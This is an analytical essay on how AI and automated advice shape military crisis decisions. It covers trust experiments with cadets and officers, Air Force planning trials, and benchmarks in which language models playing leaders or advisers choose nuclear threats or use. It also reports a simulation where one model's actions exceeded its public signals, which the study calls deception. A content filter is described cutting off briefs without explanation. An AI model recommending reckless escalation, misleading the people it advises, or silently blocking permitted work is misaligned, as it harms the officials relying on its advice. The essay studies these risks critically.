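Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, novices distrust the algorithm, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts judge it better. Only nine percentage points separate the curve's highest and lowest points. Describing the algorithm as fully tested had an even smaller effect, raising switching by less than two points.

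The curve also doesn't show that people in the middle relied on the algorithm too much. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know more. The advice was no better than guessing either, because the researchers made half of it wrong, regardless of what they told participants about its testing. Participants couldn't discover this because feedback stopped after the practice rounds.

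Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly because it resembles a junior operator's work. A head of government has more than ten seconds and rarely faces a question with a checkable answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the person who first labels the radar track than about the president, who may never learn of the label.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets followed a wrong algorithm about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. These estimates adjust for skill in the practice rounds, where the cadets did far better.

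Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a half-tested one, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration and suggest that military training may explain it. Other differences might also explain it, because the cadets all attended one American academy, while the comparison group, drawn from the public, lived mostly outside the United States and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI tools familiar.

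The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of cases. These figures probably overstate aversion to the algorithm, because they seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed. Only about half the advice was correct, so if cadets had rejected correct advice in 44% of all cases, they would have turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. They also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct something the adviser had failed to mention.

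A study of serving military personnel found more aversion to machine advice than bias toward it. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used to propose military targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

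Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too heavily on one study. People in the study trusted the machine less than a human officer, but they could still have trusted both too much. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which would help a leader. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations increased misplaced trust.

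These participants were closer to real decisions on force than Horowitz and Kahn's public sample, but they judged single strikes and could see where the information came from. A president choosing among three options usually can't see which sentences came from software, so an aversion to machine advice offers no protection if the president doesn't know software was used.

Senior officers are harder to recruit. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their generals and admirals. Almost 100 gave usable answers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including accuracy, degree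 of autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.2 points on a five-point scale) between the fewest deaths and the most. The highest level of accuracy raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. International rules raised trust by about the same amount, but whether China or Russia used the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent" from any strike system without an accountable human.

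Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers answered a question about a technology that army forces had adopted, not about advice to a leader. The descriptions also included the death toll, which nobody knows when choosing an option. Stated trust also may not predict behaviour. In the West Point study, cadets and the public had nearly the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

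### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials of software that drafts courses of action, as part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task in the second was to find ways to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The third, in Las Vegas, covered broader problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

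| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| People using traditional methods | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options workable |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% of options workable for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude gave the figures for the second trial in a speech reported in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He added that not all of the machine's options were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release. The release, carried in Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also mentioned a case in which 70% of recommendations were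 valid, and projected that one adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

The figures for the third trial come from an official article by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. None of these numbers is a company's own claim, but the Air Force runs the programme and wants it to continue, so it is not a neutral judge. The article compares the best tool with typical human performance and gives no average for the tools, so the second-best tool might be much less reliable.

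Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, someone would have to do that work while reports were still arriving.

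So 48% is a poor estimate of how an experienced staff performs on familiar problems. The comparison is a fairer test of a staff overwhelmed by an unfamiliar crisis, which does happen. Ohlund said, "The computer does not forget." He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can execute.

More options also require more checking. In the second trial, two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. A staff that spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours per problem to find the faulty ones, and would probably use a scoring rule to sort the solutions instead.

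The published results cover the quality of the drafts, but not how often people caught the bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The important question for automation bias is whether officers fix the remaining 20% or become attached to the draft. The trials were also tactical, so an option counted as "viable" if aircraft could fly it and weapons could carry it out. A president also needs to know whether an option would widen the war. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reported plans for three more trials in 2026.

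A trial at the US Army's staff college came closer to the work of a planning staff. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students working by traditional methods with two students who used several AI agents to analyse a mission and prepare the briefing. The trial is a useful test of whether a small team can replace a large one, but it can't isolate the effect of the software because the teams differed in size as well as tools. It also ended before anyone had to choose a course of action.

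### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Leaders also judge an option by what would follow if it went wrong. An option that uses drones may look safe because no pilot can die. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this impression by running nearly identical wargames in which an adversary shot down one of the players' aircraft. The aircraft was a remotely piloted drone in some games and had a crew in others.

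Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reported on seven teams. All three that lost a crew approved strikes in return, and two also sent troops to recover the wreckage and remains. An army colonel on one of these teams said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone launched strikes, though all four thought some response was necessary.

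There were only seven teams, but all three that had lost crews chose to strike and the other four did not. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to strike anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost crews. Lin-Greenberg also checked the results with a survey experiment. The results fit RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may deter better.

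The games measured how a country responds when it loses a drone, not how an adversary responds when a drone enters its airspace or attacks it. Applied to the airfield crisis, the games suggest that the president would face less pressure to retaliate if the neighbour shot down an American drone, but they don't show that the neighbour would tolerate a drone in its airspace.

Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on his book, calls this a moral hazard: people take more risks when they are less exposed to the consequences. More frequent drone missions can cancel out the lower risk of escalation from each loss. If losing a drone is one-tenth as likely to lead to strikes as losing a crew, drones stop reducing the total risk once adversaries shoot down ten times as many drones as they would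 have crewed aircraft. An option paper that rates each mission separately would not show this.

The players were national security professionals, so they resembled a leader's advisers more than the public samples did. But they made the decision themselves, with no machine advice and no staff narrowing their choices. The aircraft were also remotely piloted, and a leader might react differently to the loss of a machine that had picked its own route or target.

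### An experiment on the whole chain

Neither these studies nor the wargames tracked a machine's advice through a staff to a leader. Combining the separate findings would be risky, because each step can weaken or strengthen an error. A staff might catch the software's mistake, or might rewrite it in confident prose that makes it harder for a leader to notice.

A full experiment could use the airfield crisis. Every staff team would have access to the whole file, including both radar tracks. Half the teams would also get a summary and draft options from planning software, and the other half would get the same text under a human analyst's name. Some of the summaries would leave out the second track. Each team would have a few hours to write a two-page paper with three options. Former ministers and senior officials would then play the leader, question the staff and choose an option.

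The researchers would record whether the missing track reappeared in the paper, whether the leader asked about it, and what the leader decided. A separate group of former officials would read the complete file with plenty of time. Such a crisis may have no correct answer, but the researchers could compare the two groups' choices to see how far the shortened version had changed the decision. The researchers could also tell some leaders which passages came from software, to test whether the disclosure that Shanahan wants would make them ask better questions.

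Suppose staff teams missed the omission 60% of the time with software and 40% with a human analyst, and leaders caught one in five of the omissions the teams missed. The omission would then affect 48% of decisions with software and 32% with an analyst. An experiment would need nearly 300 papers with a planted omission to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, plus others with accurate summaries for comparison. If each team worked on four different crises and each former official read eight papers, about 75 teams and 38 officials would be enough for 300 papers. The experiment would actually need more papers than this, because papers by the same team resemble each other.

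Such an experiment should also last longer than a day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Staff who are given a new tool in the morning are likely to check it carefully that afternoon. The researchers would need to let them use it for several weeks of routine work, most of it successful, before planting the first omission.

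## Tests of language models as crisis advisers

Researchers can give a language model the same crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, then change one sentence and repeat the test, which would be impossible with a committee of former officials. They now have a great deal of data on what models choose in imaginary crises, but it is less clear what those choices indicate about the advice a staff would get.

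### Playing the leader or picking from a list

Researchers mostly use two designs. In a leader game, a model plays a head of government for many turns, and each move changes the next situation. In a fixed-list test, the model reads a short description of a crisis and makes a single choice from several courses of action. Leader games can show how a crisis builds up, but the model acts as the decision-maker and often has something to win. A fixed-list test can give the model the role of an adviser with no stake in the outcome, which is closer to the role of a planner drafting options for a president.

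The resemblance is still limited. In the airfield crisis, the planners influenced the president mainly through the options they drafted and discarded. A model that answers "B" does neither, because a researcher wrote all the options. Many leader games have the same weakness because they also give the model a menu of moves.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in the role of national leaders. In each simulation, one model ran all eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. The models, which included Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so the study now matters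 mainly for its design, which later researchers copied or reacted against.

### Nuclear use in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) is a study by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London (not the Payne who studied presidents and generals). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

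Each turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then publicly signaled what it intended and privately chose what to do. The signal and the action could differ, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The model chose its actions from a ladder of 30 steps, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

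Payne compared each model's signals with its actions. They matched about 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of force, but in the range from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne calls this deception, but bluffing is a legitimate move in such a game, so the result doesn't show that a model would mislead the staff it works for.

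At least one side signalled nuclear readiness in every game. Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but twice GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step and a random accident built into the game escalated it. No model chose any of the eight steps that conceded something to the other side.

The 95% figure may be slightly too high. Payne's ladder ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike, and he counts that strike and everything above it as tactical use. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would therefore seem to count as having used a nuclear weapon.

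The rules also help to explain the results. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful step gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' steps, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. A threat against cities had its full effect only once either side had crossed the nuclear threshold, which gave both sides a reason to cross it. One briefing included a warning that failure to act pre-emptively "means certain destruction". Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so the set-up can't fully explain the results.

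GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The deadline games also had more threatening scenarios, including a feared first strike and a plan to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a staff that had tested a model only on planning problems without time pressure would know little about what it might recommend in the last hour of an ultimatum.

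### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fixed-list test, from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells military planning software. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, 25 arms control, 25 stopping another state's nuclear programme, and 25 deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state was the decision-maker and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing 380,560 responses.

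The instructions told the model it was an adviser and asked it to recommend one action with a short reason. In the escalation scenarios, the model had five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The table shows the results for those scenarios.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
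|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

Every model chose nuclear options less often than the 40% expected from random choice. It is hard to say whether 8% or 23% is too high, because no human experts answered the same questions. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat in a scenario where Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal, and some human advisers might well do the same. The rates also depend on how desperate the scenarios were, so they don't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear threat in an ordinary crisis.

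GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers in the benchmark but crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its games. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than individual decisions. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, slightly above the highest rate in the benchmark, 47% of games would include it. Game length alone therefore can't explain why 95% of Payne's games included nuclear use, which would require a chance of nearly 10% per choice.

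The answers also varied with the state the model was advising. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threat or use was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some states, such as Pakistan, threaten early use to deter a conventional attack.

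An American staff would notice this pattern mainly when wargaming a course of action with a model playing the enemy. If the simulated North Korea made nuclear threats in a third of the runs, planners might discard a moderate option as too dangerous. They would need other evidence that Pyongyang would behave that way.

Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the sentences increased the rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A planner who adds "some are advocating a nuclear strike" to a prompt for completeness could therefore make a nuclear answer more likely without meaning to.

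A model's answers on escalation did not reliably predict its other answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control in 54% of its answers. Only GLM and Gemini declined more often, about 70% of the time. All eight models almost always advised states against building nuclear weapons. When asked how to stop another state's nuclear programme, they mostly chose the middle of three levels of intervention.

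The fixed list also left out some of what the models would have proposed. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. Few of their alternatives were new. Most combined listed options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, or cooperation on arms control if the other side accepted certain terms. Real option papers contain many such conditions, which may matter more to a president than the option's label.

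### What happens if a staff asks once

Across the eight models, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. When exactly four runs agree, two runs picked at random will differ 40% of the time. On the remaining third of prompts, where no more than three runs agreed, they will differ at least 60% of the time. Averaged over all the prompts, a staff that asked the same question twice would get two different recommendations at least 29% of the time.

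Many of these differences are minor, such as threatening conventional force instead of using it. But on 24% of prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. In the airfield crisis, an officer who ran the model once might receive a well-argued case for reinforcing the ally and never learn that another run would have produced an equally fluent case for a nuclear threat. If a second agency used the same model and got a different answer, officials might assume that the two agencies had different evidence.

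Asking a model the same question repeatedly would show how much its answers vary. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. A single query would miss that recommendation 80% of the time, five queries would miss it 33% of the time, and 20 queries about 1%. The extra queries would take little effort, but a staff shouldn't treat the results as a vote, because they show only what the model usually produces.

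The benchmark may overstate the problem a little. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, which a staff wouldn't normally do, and order had a small effect on the answers. They also set the models' "temperature", which controls the randomness in word choice, to 1. A lower setting would probably make the answers more uniform, but it would not make the advice sounder. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

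The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Two allied staffs that asked the same model the same question, each in its own language, could get different advice.

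### When models escalated less

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) showed that a user can reduce escalation without technical skill. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They ran each version ten times. Each country's score rose with the severity of its actions.

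| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.4 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.6 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also cut the number of nuclear actions from about six across the ten runs to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But results from one small model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and scores still rose during the 14 days even with the best instructions. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so in some of the calmer runs a country may have given in.

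For a leader, the more important lesson may be that one sentence of instructions can greatly change a model's advice. Someone chooses that sentence, just as someone chooses the weight in a scoring rule, and the president should know about both choices.

What a model stands to gain by escalating seems to matter as well. Kenneth Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models follow prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Five models faced a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade dispute, each with three options:

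- Negotiate, for a certain gain of 0.5 points.
- Match the rival's move, for a 50% chance of 1 point.
- Escalate, for a 25% chance of 2 points.

All three are worth 0.5 points on average. In more than 700 decisions in English, the models escalated only once. They took moderate risks more often when the text described them as losing. In the border dispute, they matched the rival's move 75% of the time when facing a loss and 32% when facing a gain. In a French version of that dispute, they still escalated rarely, in about 5% of decisions.

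Claude Sonnet 4, which appeared in both of Payne's studies, escalated at most once in the English scenarios of 2025 but crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 86% of its games in 2026. In the earlier study, escalation had no higher average payoff than negotiation, no one retaliated, and there were no nuclear options. The contrast suggests that a test's design can affect the result as much as the choice of model does.

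In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a similar view by changing a game one step at a time. In the first game, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one state, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still backed away. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used.

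League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell whether the goal or the menu explains why their results differ from his. They propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goal and the menu separately. Others blame the escalation on training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about compromise. These explanations are compatible, since a model might learn escalatory reasoning from its training data but use it mainly when a game rewards winning.

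If the options a model produces depend mainly on the goal it is given, a staff should word its requests carefully. The same model could produce very different lists for "Stop further attacks without widening the war" and "defeat the neighbour's missile force". Presidents often ask for options before they have settled on an aim, so the person who types the request may have to supply one.

Supplying more background may also help. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in which the model received doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames. Each side tended to use nuclear weapons when it faced defeat in the theatre, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with people. But the match with human exercises is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model may have repeated the lessons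 it was given.

### From a simulated crisis to a real staff

These tests don't directly show what would reach a president. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 10% of its answers, that threat would not appear in 10% of option papers, because planners, lawyers, the Joint Staff and civilian officials would all see the draft first, and a reckless recommendation is easy to notice. A model that is restrained in tests may also not stay restrained in a crisis, since changing the goal, deadline or wording it is given can alter its advice.

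The artificial setting may change the models' answers. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model that gives a recommendation in a test might therefore refuse to give one to an officer in a real crisis.

Models are also poor substitutes for human players as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17–33% of the time. The models chose more severe actions in the second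 round, but their explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. An official who skimmed the explanations might miss how forceful the recommended action was.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), another project led by Scale AI, is the test closest to real staff work. It gave twenty models fictional planning files of ten to twelve documents each, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The models had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words, the step before a staff develops courses of action. Experienced planners drew up 1,257 points to check, and another model graded the analyses after the researchers had compared its judgements with those of four planners.

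The best model got 62% of the points right. Models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. They did especially badly at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%). About six in ten failures were omissions. Each brief also contained about four of the mistakes the planners had listed, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. In the airfield crisis, that mistake would remove the word "probably" from the attribution before any options were drafted.

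No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so a tired team might do no better. The four planners also agreed only moderately on what counted as a pass. Still, the results suggest that a machine-drafted option paper is more likely to omit a consideration than to recommend nuclear war, and the officers reviewing it would find the omission harder to spot. In the small deputies committee game, by contrast, GPT-4 suggested steps that people had missed, but a model may add ideas to a list and still leave out the judgement on which the choice depends.

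MA-Bench is also the only one of these studies to include models close to the current frontier, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Payne's games and the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark used GPT, Claude and Gemini models that newer versions have replaced, and the prospect-theory study used the even older GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The exact rates from these older models shouldn't be applied to a model in use today. But several generations of models have been sensitive to goals, wording and repetition, so a staff should assume that a new model is too until tests show otherwise.

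Newer models can also fail in ways that older studies hardly recorded. In MA-Bench, the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief for one of the ten crises, and four of the five briefs for another, mid-sentence and without explanation. Refusals had been very rare in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, where the models only had to choose an option and give a short reason. If this happened in a crisis, a staff that relied on such a model for its first draft would have to write the paper itself, with less time than if it had done so from the start.

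## Observation of AI systems in military use

Wargames and tests of language models show what happens in imaginary crises. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US Central Command used AI to find and rank targets from the first day of the American campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Much is public about AI in this war, but it comes from officials' speeches and testimony, unnamed insiders and the supplier's demonstrations. Nobody has released records comparable to the tapes from the *Vincennes* or the minutes of Kennedy's meetings.

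The public evidence gets thinner higher up the chain.

| Level | What AI is known to have done | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Marked objects in images and matched weapons to targets | How often it was wrong |
| Operational | Helped Central Command list and rank targets | How much of the list came from software, and how carefully staff checked it |
| Strategic | Gave the Joint Staff access to the same picture | Whether anyone used it to weigh Iran against other regions |
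| Grand strategic | Gave the president access to the picture, according to one official | Whether it shaped any option he considered |

### Inside the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to analyze drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since.

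Maven shows the user a single map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in a drone or satellite feed. When the user selects the box, the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, comparing distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven therefore combines the fusion software and the scoring rule discussed earlier, and connects them to the weapons.

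Maven speeds up a process that armed forces already had. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with available munitions.
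4. A lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write orders for the units that will fly.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The quoted passage does not include the number of mistakes each cell made. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting from "days into seconds", and that coordinating targets across Central Command's region had gone from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). These two figures presumably describe different tasks, and a reader who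 remembers only "seconds" will overestimate how fast a whole campaign plan can change.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September. All the combatant commands now use it, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* puts peak use during the air campaign at about 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The article estimates that a heavy individual user gets through 250,000 tokens a day, so peak use matched that of 80,000 heavy users. The token count measures how much text passed through the models, but not how much of it anyone read or acted on.

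Iran seems to have noticed the dependence on computing. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The better-informed players in the CSIS wargames had been wary of hitting such sites.

### What Claude contributed

Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven when the war began, but accounts of its role conflict. The Washington Post described Maven as "powered by Claude" and reported that it had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to extracts in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) attributes the story to people familiar with the system. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that does not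 recommend targets. It says Claude helps other modules work together and makes the system easier to operate, and that the parts that merge data and assess damage are older than any language model.

Both accounts could be partly right. For example, an officer might type a request for all missile batteries near a port, most important first. Claude might interpret the request and write up the answer while other software supplies the locations and the ranking. The officer would see one reply and might reasonably credit Claude with all of it. Neither account explains how the system scores "importance", which matters more for the information chain than which software produced the answer. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that Maven also recommends weapons, taking stockpiles and past performance into account, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If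 so, software is also involved in the lawyer's review.

In a sworn statement in June, Stanley credited a different model, saying that a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Fields, 2026, *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*). The government used the statement to defend an xAI data centre in a pollution lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS says that Anthropic had supplied the language models in Maven until then, and quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Grok may have helped through another system, but the quoted parts of the statement don't describe what it did.

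The models that officers use are also changing, and officers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for the next. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon had increased the number of companies authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight.

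### What the target counts measure

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Target databases normally exist before a war, and *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) refers to earlier planning for a sustained campaign. Many of the first day's targets had probably been on a list for weeks, so staff may have had more time to check them than the pace of the strikes suggests.

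It is also unclear how much of the increase came from software. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS reports a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but does not explain the baseline. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from that of more aircraft or better missiles. Reports are also imprecise about what Maven contributed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) includes Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets struck with Maven's help, whereas The Decoder says Israeli missiles killed him.

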